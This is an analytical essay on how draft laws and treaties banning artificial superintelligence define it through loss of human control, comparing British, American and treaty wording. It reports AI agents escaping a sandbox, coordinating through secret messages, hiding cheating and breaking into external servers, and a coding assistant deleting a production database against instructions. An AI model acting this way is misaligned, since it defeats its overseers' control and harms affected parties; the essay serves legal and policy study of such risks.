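# Loss of control as part of the legal definition of prohibited AI

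## What a legal definition of banned AI has to do

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is artificial intelligence far more capable than humans across most cognitive tasks. Some campaigners, researchers and legislators want governments to outlaw it before anyone builds it, and in 2025 and 2026 they drafted legal texts to do so. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September 2026 to prevent the development of ASI. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* that the bill was drafted by ControlAI, a non-profit that warns that such systems could cause human extinction. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the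 Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt AI progress short of ASI.

None of these texts is in force. Private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law, the American bill seems unlikely to pass, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. The drafters still had to decide how to describe what people must not build, and the drafters of any later ban will have to do the same.

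A law can't identify artificial superintelligence (ASI) by a formula, as a drug law can identify a molecule, and several drafters have described ASI partly as something humans would be unable to stop, direct or oversee. That part of a definition is its control element, and the part about what the system can do is its capability element. The control element reflects the fear of loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control.

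### What the definition is for

Developers need to know early what a definition prohibits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment for policymakers, estimates that building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company wants to know before spending that money whether the result will be a crime. Ex ante verifiability means that someone can establish, before a system exists, before its release, or at least before it does harm, that it meets the definition.

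An inspector uses the legal definition to work out what to look for, such as chips, electricity use, test results or research plans. Prosecutors need it to know what they have to prove. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it an offence to intentionally engage in activities designed to develop an ASI system, or to recklessly risk developing one, and an individual could go to prison for life. To get a conviction, the prosecution would have to prove the defendant's intention or recklessness, which is called the mental element of the offence. A jury couldn't find that an engineer intended to build ASI without first knowing what counts as ASI.

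These jobs conflict. A ban on "any system that has disabled a national government" would give the prosecutor an easy case, but the developer couldn't use it to tell beforehand whether a system would be prohibited. A ban on training runs above a certain size works for the developer, inspector and prosecutor, but it may catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

### Inputs, capabilities and control

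Drafters have three broad ways to mark out a banned system.

A law can define banned AI by its inputs. The usual input is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A measurable limit of this sort is a parameter threshold. It is a proxy for the danger the law is meant to prevent, and it can become a less accurate measure of that danger over time.

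Lawmakers can define banned AI by capability. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI agents that "can generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities". Other scholars have tried to make this approach usable by regulators. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of governance proposals, describes a scheme by Pacchiardi and colleagues that would sort models under the EU's AI Act by their performance in four cognitive domains, without relying on compute.

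A law can also define banned AI by outcome or control. ControlAI's bill does this, covering AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

Inputs are the easiest of these to check in advance but the furthest from the harm. An engineer can calculate the FLOP of a training run before it starts, but Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system. Loss of control is what people actually worry about, but it is very hard to assess by testing a system, partly because control isn't a property of the system alone.

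### What a system can do, tends to do and has the chance to do

Some vocabulary is needed here. A model is the trained component, the file of numbers that training produces. In wording by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, that *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) collects, the model is the core of an AI system, and the system as a whole influences its environment through recommendations, predictions or decisions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) breaks the whole down further and writes it as

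S = (M, H, E, U)

where M is the model and H the harness, the software that gives the model its prompts, memory, tools and credentials. E is the environment in which it acts, and U is the user or institution that hands it authority. Changing which commands the model can reach may change what happens without altering a single number inside it.

Whether humans keep control of an AI system depends on more than what the system is able to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried". By this definition, a system may be able to disable its own off switch and never do so.

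What a system tends to do is its propensity. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, worked out a way to measure propensities and showed why they behave differently from capabilities. In standard test theory, a system of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b with probability

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1 and a sets its steepness. More ability never hurts. For a propensity the researchers multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so that success is likely only inside a band, with too little of the trait on one side and too much on the other. The width of the band depends on the task. Their example is a system that likes red and must choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight fondness for red is enough to spoil the choice, whereas with $200 in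 the blue pot the fondness has to be strong.

They then pushed six families of language models towards and away from particular traits and found that propensities and capabilities together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The band is difficult to write into law. Drafters can define a capability as "at or above" some level, but how much of a tendency is too much varies with what the system is doing. The experiments covered colour preference, risk aversion, introversion and willingness to make claims without knowing the answer. They did not cover resistance to shutdown, so it is a guess that the result carries over.

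Another factor is opportunity, meaning what the system's surroundings allow. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) divides opportunity into the deployment context (where people use the system and for what), its affordances (the resources and openings available to it) and its permissions (what its operators authorise it to do). The paper concentrates on these outside factors because researchers still understand too little about how capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control. Many safeguards also act on opportunity. Safeguards are measures around or inside a system that limit what it does, such as isolation from the internet, monitoring, and training to refuse certain requests.

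The factors combined in an incident in July 2026. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a sandbox (an isolated test environment), reached the open internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had the skill to escape and used it, and the sandbox had a gap. A tighter sandbox would have contained the same agents, and it isn't obvious whether a law should then classify them as a different kind of system.

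European regulators already keep these factors apart. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists capabilities, such as evading human oversight, separately from propensities, such as harmfully resisting changes to one's goals. A third list covers affordances and other circumstances, including the level of human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise treats the ability to undermine control separately from how often and why a system uses it. It describes current capabilities as insufficient for a loss of control, citing the *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 edition came out before the July escape.

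"Loss of control" has no single meaning, so anyone writing it into a criminal statute has little settled usage to draw on. Under the EU code, it covers the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Stix and colleagues compare this with the 2025 definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, which applies only to systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". They describe a coding assistant that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This would count under the EU wording but not under the report's, because people regained control easily. They also reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage.

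### From superior intelligence to escape

The best-known definition of superintelligence has no control element. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word for an intellect that far outperforms humans at cognitive work "in virtually all domains of interest". The book is largely a warning about such systems escaping human control, but Bostrom argues for that danger separately from the definition, so a perfectly obedient machine could qualify. Kolt's wording also has no control element.

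Later definitions include the danger itself. In 2025 or 2026 a drafter could find definitions with and without it, sometimes from supporters of the same campaign. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, an earlier proposal to let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency, defined superintelligence without mentioning intelligence, as AI that can autonomously "compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". According to the summary from Sanders's office, the Sanders–Casar bill would cover systems that surpass human intelligence, systems able to overthrow governments, and systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands".

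Adding the control element makes a definition harder to check, but one reason to include it is that it identifies the harm a ban is meant to prevent. Few supporters of a ban object to machine intelligence in itself. Sobel calls superintelligence a threat to national security and warns that delaying international talks makes people more likely to be unable to control AI. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion piece calling for a ban, argues for steering companies away from "uncontrollable superintelligence", and its case depends mostly on the word "uncontrollable".

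The control element also keeps useful tools outside the ban. In a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026, which Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces, Lord Tarassenko described a five-level scale from Google DeepMind on which the top level outperforms every human. On that scale AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is already superhuman within its narrow field. A ban on superhuman performance would need exceptions for AlphaFold and for later tools in fields such as chemistry or weather forecasting. A ban on systems that can defeat human control would need no such exceptions because it would not cover these tools. ControlAI's campaign relies on this distinction. California Insider's *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* quotes the campaign's statement, which contrasts the benefits of specialised AI with the danger superintelligence poses to security.

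Limiting the ban to general systems would also exempt AlphaFold, which weakens the second reason. That reason is stronger for general systems that people can still direct. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that the way to avoid the risks of superintelligence is to "distribute it widely and give every person the ability to direct it". A definition based on performance would ban what he proposes, while one based only on loss of control would allow it if he is right that people could direct it. Most supporters of a ban think he is wrong, but they would have to prove it under the second definition.

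The British government has declined to take a position on how to define superintelligence or whether it can be built. Asked about it in the House of Lords on 26 January 2026, the minister called it "the subject of ongoing debate regarding its definition and whether it is achievable", according to the transcript on Westminster Brief. On 3 February another minister, Lord Leong, again spoke of "considerable debate", in an exchange also published on Parallel Parliament. This answer is convenient for a government that has promised AI legislation and not produced it, but it was accurate. In the debate of 29 January, two peers described superintelligence in ways that would lead to bans on different systems. Lord Clement-Jones defined it as AI surpassing human intelligence across all domains, while Baroness Foster spoke of systems capable of outsmarting experts, compromising national security and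 upending international stability.

### Who decides and who enforces

A statute binds people and companies within one country. The legislature writes the definition, often leaving details to a minister. Under ControlAI's bill, the Secretary of State would specify the precursors of ASI, meaning resources, skills or research aims regulated because they lead towards it. Courts then decide whether a defendant broke the law. The bill provides for prison for individuals and fines for companies of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A convicting court would also have to order the forfeiture of the relevant models and equipment. The American bill would create a federal oversight committee. Its penalties would be up to twenty years in prison for the individuals in charge of an offending company and forced dissolution for the company.

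A treaty binds states, and there is usually no prosecutor. Governments negotiate the definition, pass domestic laws to carry it out, and watch each other. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and both countries would also verify compliance by their own means. A state in breach would face sanctions or visa bans, and as a last resort the coalition would disrupt the project. The definition therefore has to work when the government judging a breach is a rival that distrusts the accused state, and when intelligence agencies may not want to reveal the evidence. According to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, ControlAI intends its domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement, so a phrase written for a British jury might one day have to work in a treaty too.

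Several peers doubted that a ban could be enforced. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium unenforceable. Lord Markham noted that nuclear weapons have spread even though they need large, visible facilities, and he expected superintelligence to be much easier to hide. Scher and colleagues disagree, because frontier AI development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that inspectors can find and monitor. This is a good answer for a ban on large training runs, but a much weaker one for a ban on systems that can escape control, because inspectors cannot learn from counting chips whether the system running on them would stop when ordered to.

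## How draft laws and treaties write loss of control into the definition

### Two American definitions that ban nothing

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report their most powerful AI models to the federal government. The order called them "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and "dual-use" is an export-law term for things with both civilian and military uses. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but later drafters reused some of its phrases.

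The order's definition covered models trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning to predict missing parts of the data), with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in a wide range of settings. It also required that the model "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make or obtain weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" by deception or obfuscation.

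Evasion was only an example, so a model that could teach an amateur to make nerve gas would still have counted even if it never deceived anyone. The word "permitting" leaves it unclear who does the evading, since it covers both a model that deceives its developer and a criminal who uses a model to hide from the police.

In practice companies didn't have to settle that question, because until the Commerce Secretary set technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. The order based the duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The duty's stated purpose was to ensure a continued supply of safe and reliable AI, including for national defence.

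Two senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, went further and defined ASI by name. On 29 September 2025 they introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress with the number S. 2938. For its purposes, ASI is AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" all of these characteristics:

1. It can make software work "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time" in open-ended environments, towards broad objectives.
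2. It can make software "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in most domains or tasks.
3. It can give software, potentially, "the capacity to independently modify or enhance its own functions", and the changes "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", posing "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

A system has to meet all three conditions, which narrows the definition, but the wording of the third, the control element, widens it again. The wording contains five expressions of possibility, covering AI that someone "can easily" modify so that it "can enable" a piece of software to "potentially" show a "capacity" for changes that "could plausibly" get around human control. A coding agent that can edit the file listing its own permissions arguably satisfies the whole phrase.

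The same item is narrow in another way, because it covers only escape by self-modification. A system that persuaded a person to release it, without altering itself, would not meet the definition. The closing words about risks to humanity are grammatically ambiguous. They may be an extra condition that somebody has to prove, or the drafters' comment on why self-modification is dangerous.

These defects matter less than they would in a criminal statute, because S. 2938 does not ban ASI. It regulates developers of "advanced" systems, which the bill defines as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. A developer that deploys a system without complying faces a fine of at least $1 million a day. The Energy Secretary may propose a different definition of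 "advanced", but it takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution.

ASI appears in the bill mainly as something for the Department to study. Officials would help Congress judge whether tested systems could reach ASI, and would draw up options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". The bill also lists exceeding human oversight as a separate possibility for officials to assess, although its own definition of ASI already includes getting round oversight. (A further term, "loss-of-control scenario", describes incidents and plays no part in defining ASI.)

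In the bill's opening section, the sponsors justify it on the grounds that AI is advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains" and Congress needs test data before it decides how to regulate. A loose definition is tolerable for that purpose because officials can study a system without first proving that it belongs to a prohibited class.

### Definitions by catastrophe

Scher and colleagues do want a prohibition, and their treaty defines ASI by the worst harm it could cause. The web version, in *Article II* on the site for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines ASI as any AI with "sufficiently superhuman cognitive performance" to be able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

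The word "successfully" implies loss of control, since an AI could succeed only if people failed to stop it. The definition does not otherwise mention control or oversight. The phrase about cognitive performance excludes systems that are dangerous for reasons other than their intelligence. A crude program that a government had wired to its nuclear arsenal might be able to kill everyone, but it wouldn't be ASI.

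"Destruction" is a very high threshold, perhaps higher than the drafters need. Their paper says the gravest risk comes from systems "capable enough to permanently disempower humanity", and that extinction would plausibly follow. A system that could seize power permanently but could not exterminate people would be what the drafters fear, yet on a literal reading it would fall outside their definition. They could reply that any system strong enough to rule humanity permanently is strong enough to destroy it. They may be right, but a government accused of a breach would dispute that.

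In the body of their paper, Scher and colleagues describe ASI differently, as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". A system that was brilliant at weapons design and strategy but mediocre at poetry would not fit this description, even if it could destroy humanity.

They want a ban because they think developers are not on course to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, before someone builds ASI. They report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, and they call that risk unacceptable. Waiting to see whether a system meets the definition would be unsafe, so the treaty relies on limits on training and research, and presumes that anyone who breaks those limits without authorisation is trying to build ASI.

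Sanders and Casar used a similar phrase in a proposed criminal statute, which they announced on 3 September 2026 with a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Under the summary's definition, a system counts as ASI if it shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks". It also counts if it can "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing or undermining the American government.

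Much of this wording looks borrowed. The phrases "easily modified" and "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" are also in S. 2938, and "plan and execute" is close to the treaty's wording. In S. 2938, matching human performance was one of three conditions, and a system that met all three broke no law. In the Sanders–Casar summary, however, it is enough by itself for a ban with prison sentences.

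The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September, and the full text is now public. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, links to it as S. 5493. The definition appears to have changed in the intervening three weeks. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the first limb of the published text as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) both use "exceeds". By these accounts, a machine that only equals humans no longer counts as ASI. The second limb now covers the "destruction or disempowerment" of humanity, which closes the gap in the treaty's wording.

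The summary's example doesn't fit that phrase well, because overthrowing one government, let alone "undermining" it, is far less than disempowering humanity. If a court used the example to interpret this part of the definition, a system could qualify by doing much less harm than the main words suggest.

Sanders and Casar justify the ban by loss of control. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Sanders proposes to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control", and Casar wants Congress to ban AI "too powerful to control". The first limb of the definition is much wider because it has no control element. It would prohibit a system that outperformed people at most tasks even if the system obeyed every instruction. This makes the limb easier to apply, because nobody has to show that control would fail. The sponsors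 could defend the extra breadth by predicting that such a capable machine can't be relied on to stay obedient, but the limb would apply even if that prediction were wrong.

A separate part of the Sanders–Casar bill covers abilities closer to escape. It would also ban systems with any of several "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include deceiving humans and modifying their own functions. The bill therefore treats self-modification as a sign that ASI may be coming, whereas S. 2938 includes it in the definition of ASI.

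Both American bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass first. According to Reason, Casar said in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress.

### Defeating the British state

Of the five texts, only the British bill lists the authorities an AI system must be able to defeat. Clause 3 of ControlAI's draft covers AI that "can cause serious damage" to British security "because of" its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities as they carry out their functions. These authorities are the armed forces, the UK government, the intelligence services and the police.

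ControlAI wrote the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and Sobel presented it on 8 September 2026. The main sentence of clause 3 seems almost unchanged from the draft. In the version Pinsent Masons quoted after the bill's introduction, the only difference is "capability" instead of "capabilities". The change is trivial because "or" joins the five verbs in both versions, so any one of them is enough.

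The verbs vary widely in strength. Neutralising the armed forces amounts to winning a war, but an AI system could circumvent the police, in the ordinary sense of the word, by helping a gang move money unseen. Such a system falls outside clause 3 only because the clause requires serious damage to national security, and the draft defines neither "serious damage" nor "security".

"Because of" adds a causal link that could exclude some very dangerous systems. A system that could design a pandemic virus could plainly cause serious damage, but the virus would do that damage whether or not the system had defeated any authority. A prosecutor might answer that the intelligence services and the police exist partly to prevent biological attacks, so a system that helped someone carry one out had circumvented them. If a court accepted that argument, the causal link would exclude very little.

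Clause 3 does not require a superintelligence to match or exceed human performance, or to have general ability. The draft also defines an AI system broadly, covering any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways "not fully specified in advance by its developers". A computer worm that adapted to each network it entered and could silence police and military communications might therefore count as artificial superintelligence (ASI), even if it could do nothing else. ControlAI might welcome that result. But the bill uses "artificial superintelligence" as a label for a kind of threat, so a scientist's idea of superintelligence would be a poor guide to what the clause covers.

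The list of authorities omits the system's developer, as well as Parliament, the courts and the regulators. If a model locked its engineers out but the police could still cut power to the data centre, the model would have escaped its developer's control without meeting clause 3. Leaving out the developer is defensible in a national security bill, since companies lose control of software fairly often and usually get it back.

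When Sobel introduced the bill, he described features that clause 3 does not include. Pinsent Masons quote him telling Parliament that no one "knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". He described an entity "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down", and a rogue power "under no one's command". Automated AI research appears elsewhere in the draft as a precursor, but a system can be ASI without improving itself, copying itself, resisting shutdown or being free of human command. A hostile state's obedient cyberweapon would fit the clause if it could do enough damage by disabling the authorities on the list.

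The government will not support the bill. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that ministers have not ruled out narrower measures on national security risks. Sobel seems to have expected little more, and wrote beforehand that the bill would make the government "reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

### The wording side by side

| Text | Modal wording | Whose control fails | Severity of harm | Structure | "Easily modified" | Legal consequence |
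|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (in force 2023–2025) | "exhibits, or could be" modified to exhibit | Humans in general | Serious risk to national security, the economy or public health | Cumulative build features, plus any one serious danger | Yes | Reports to government; no ban |
| S. 2938 (2025) | "can", "potentially", "could plausibly" | Humans in general | "Substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity" | Three cumulative conditions | Yes | No ban; testing duties depend on training compute |
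| Treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025) | "could" | Humanity, by implication | Destruction of humanity | Single test | No | Ban, which states apply through limits on training and research |
| Bill by Sanders and Casar (2026) | "exceeds"; "sufficient capabilities to" | Nobody in the first limb; humanity in the second | None in the first limb; destruction or disempowerment of humanity in the second | Two alternative limbs | Yes, in the summary of 3 September | Ban; up to 20 years in prison |
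| Bill by ControlAI (2026) | "can" | Armed forces, UK government, intelligence services, police | Serious damage to UK security | Single test with a causal link | No | Ban; up to life in prison |

The bill with the harsher penalty requires the lesser harm. The British bill allows a life sentence and requires only serious damage to one country's security, while the Sanders–Casar bill sets a maximum of twenty years even for building a machine that could destroy humanity. This is partly because the British drafters were writing for a national parliament, and British ministers and courts already deal with threats to national security. The lesser harm is also easier to prove, since an expert witness can say more about an attack on police communications than about human extinction.

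Without the "easily modified" wording, a company could stop one easy step short of a prohibited system and leave its customers to take that step. But the wording also means that a model's legal status could change without any change to the model. If researchers published an easier way to strip out its restrictions or extend its abilities, a lawful model already on thousands of computers might suddenly count as ASI. None of the three texts with this wording specifies how easy the modification must be, or for whom, although one that takes a leading laboratory an afternoon may be beyond everyone else.

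"Can" and "could" raise a similar difficulty. A court might read the British "can" as covering what a system is able to do in its current setting, with its current access. The treaty's "could" more naturally includes what the system would be able to do if it escaped or acquired more computers. Neither text specifies which circumstances to assume. The choice matters a great deal for a model on an isolated machine, which may be unable to do any damage now but able to do enormous damage once somebody connects it to the internet.

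The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how much the definitions differ. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, which used the escape to argue for his bill, the agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages to coordinate it, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The agents' conduct is close to the 2023 order's example of evading oversight by deception or obfuscation. It would meet S. 2938's definition only if the agents could also modify themselves. Breaking into a company's servers also doesn't show that they could destroy humanity or seriously damage British security by defeating the police, as other definitions require. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, whether they count as ASI would probably depend on whether they outperform humans at most tasks, not on the escape. The bill could cover them for what they did in July only through its list of precursors.

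All five definitions describe what a system can do, and none requires a tendency to disobey. S. 2938 comes nearest because it refers to autonomous operation and independent self-modification, but a system could have both abilities and never use them against its operators. Drafters have good reason to leave tendencies out, since they are hard to measure and a developer could always promise that its system was well behaved. A control element of this kind therefore applies equally to powerful AI that people do control. Zuckerberg plans to give everyone a superintelligence that they can direct. Under the British bill, such a system would be prohibited if one user could direct it to disable the police and the army, even if it followed orders faithfully.

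## Where the definition becomes circular

People who call a ban on uncontrollable AI circular may mean different things. Some mean that the definition uses the term it is supposed to explain, but few of the drafts do this. Others mean that the ban is true by definition, since almost nobody favours building AI that people can't control, but a rule that everyone agrees with can still be good law. Still others may mean that a system's legal status depends on how strong its safeguards and the local police are, which is the serious defect.

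### Terms that refer to themselves

A strictly circular definition uses a term to define itself, such as a statute that defines a weapon as "anything used as a weapon". None of the main definitions of ASI does this. Clause 3 of ControlAI's bill relies on damage to national security and the defeat of certain authorities, and a reader can understand those words without knowing what ASI is.

The bill's definitions of precursors depend more heavily on the term "ASI system". A precursor resource must be essential to a process that contributes materially to "the development of an ASI system". A precursor skill must be one whose growth is "reasonably regarded as indicative of proximity to an ASI system". These definitions aren't circular either, because clause 3 defines ASI without mentioning precursors. But they can't be clearer than clause 3, since anyone who is unsure what ASI is will also be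 unsure what is close to it. The draft reduces the problem by naming some precursors outright, such as compute and hacking ability.

The only circular provisions are drafting errors. Subsection (3) of clause 6 refers to itself, explaining when an AI system acts with "material autonomy" "for the purposes of subsection (3)". Subsection (5) refers to regulations under subsection (5), which gives no power to make any. Both cross-references are one number too high, probably because someone turned an earlier subsection into a paragraph and forgot to update the cross-references. A court would probably read them as the drafters intended.

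### A ban that nobody opposes

Casar's call for Congress to ban AI "too powerful to control" is hard to disagree with, and the companies building the most advanced AI have made similar promises, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders lists. Meta said in 2025 that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay releases if its models outpaced its safeguards. Sanders's office complains that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises.

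A company can answer that its models are still under control, so the promise doesn't apply yet. That is harder for OpenAI to argue after its agents escaped in July 2026, but it could still describe the escape as a fault in one test environment. The senator and the companies agree on the rule but disagree about whether it applies, and a statute that banned "uncontrollable AI" without further detail would not settle that.

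A ban on AI that escapes human control prohibits something nobody defends. This is a weakness, but many useful laws do the same, including the British law against dangerous driving. That law works because the statute sets a standard, driving far below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and jurors have seen enough driving to apply it. Jurors would have no such experience of artificial superintelligence, and the experts who might advise them disagree about how much control is enough.

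The same thing happens in British politics. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in September 2026 to support Sobel's bill. They called superintelligence a "national and international security threat". The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, which it could do without defending superintelligence.

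The first limb of the Sanders–Casar definition avoids this problem because it has no control element and because some people, including Zuckerberg, openly defend building the systems it covers. Unlike Casar's slogan, that limb takes a position in a real dispute.

### One model, two buildings and two states

An invented example shows what follows if a system's legal status depends on whatever is holding it back.

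Suppose that a single scale could measure both a system's power to break free and do damage, and the strength of whatever resists it. No such scale exists. Let C be the system's capability, G the strength of the safeguards around it, and A the strength of the state's authorities. The system can do serious harm only if it gets past the safeguards and then defeats the authorities, so the law treats it as ASI if

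C > G and C > A.

A company runs copies of a model with C = 60 in two buildings in a weak state and two in a strong state. In each state, one building is an isolated laboratory whose safeguards can hold anything up to 70, and the other is an ordinary data centre with an internet connection, whose safeguards can hold anything up to 40. The weak state's army, police and intelligence services can cope with anything up to 50, and the strong state's can cope with anything up to 80.

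| | Weak state (A = 50) | Strong state (A = 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated laboratory (G = 70) | Legal, because the safeguards would hold | Legal |
| Connected data centre (G = 40) | Illegal ASI | Legal, because the authorities would cope |

The model is identical in all four cases. An engineer who copied it from the laboratory to the data centre would create an illegal system in the weak state but not in the strong state.

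The answers also change over time. If a researcher found a flaw in the weak state's laboratory and G fell from 70 to 45, a lawful research project would become illegal ASI. If the weak state bought better cyberdefences and A rose from 50 to 65, the copy in its data centre would become legal. The date of such a change could affect the penalty under the British bill, which counts a continuing offence again for each day it lasts and lets the court add a daily fine of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily worldwide turnover.

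Nobody would know these numbers exactly, either. Suppose the engineers estimate the strength of the laboratory's safeguards at 70, and the true strength is normally distributed around that estimate with a standard deviation of 10. There is then about a 16 per cent chance that the safeguards are weaker than 60, in which case a company in the weak state would possess an illegal system even though it had made its estimate honestly.

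The real drafts don't use scores, but some have the same dependence. ControlAI's bill would even require the government to raise A. Clause 34 calls for plans to coordinate the armed forces, intelligence services and police if someone develops ASI, and the government would have to rehearse the plans at least every six months. If the rehearsals worked, fewer AI systems could render those authorities ineffective, so clause 3 would cover fewer systems.

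Clause 32 would have the Home Secretary seek a worldwide ban on "ASI systems", which clause 3 defines by the danger they pose to the United Kingdom. Read literally, this would have British diplomats ask Brazil to ban AI that could defeat the British police. Negotiators would no doubt change this, but they would then have to decide whose police to use as the test. If each country used its own, the same model would be ASI in some member states and not in others, and models are easy to copy across borders. The treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids these differences between states because its definition depends on whether an AI could destroy humanity as a whole. However, what that definition covers would still change over time as humanity's defences change.

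### Whether safeguards count

Much of the instability comes from letting safeguards affect the definition. A drafter can count safeguards or ignore them, but either choice has drawbacks.

If safeguards count, a developer can avoid the ban by claiming that its system is under control because the model can't damage anything from inside an isolated laboratory. The prosecution would have to prove that the isolation would fail, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. The developer might sincerely believe its claim, as OpenAI presumably expected its sandbox to hold in July. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating what their supervisors had asked. An escape would show that the developer lacked control, but the harm might already be done.

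If safeguards don't count, a court has to ask what the system could do without them, which depends on its skill at hacking, persuasion, planning and so on. The control element then becomes a test of capability. The definition would also prohibit powerful systems that people can easily direct, although one reason for mentioning control was to exempt such systems.

There is a decent case for counting a developer's precautions when deciding whether its AI is prohibited. Safety law usually gives credit for precautions, and a developer that gets none for a better sandbox has less reason to build one. But this approach works best where people can survive failures and learn from them. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so advanced that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, the law shouldn't rely on a developer's confidence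 in its own containment.

A drafter could also ignore the developer's safeguards but still consider the strength of the authorities. Clause 3 arguably does this, since it lists the authorities but not safeguards. In the example, the model would then be ASI in both of the weak state's buildings and in neither of the strong state's, so moving the file would change its classification only if it crossed the border.

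The definition in the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covers models "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" against misuse of their dangerous capabilities. The order's "easily modified" wording has a similar purpose. Paul Scharre explained the reason for it in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A foundation model then cost tens of millions of dollars to train, but further training costing a few hundred dollars could often remove its refusals, so such a safeguard is a poor reason to treat a model as harmless.

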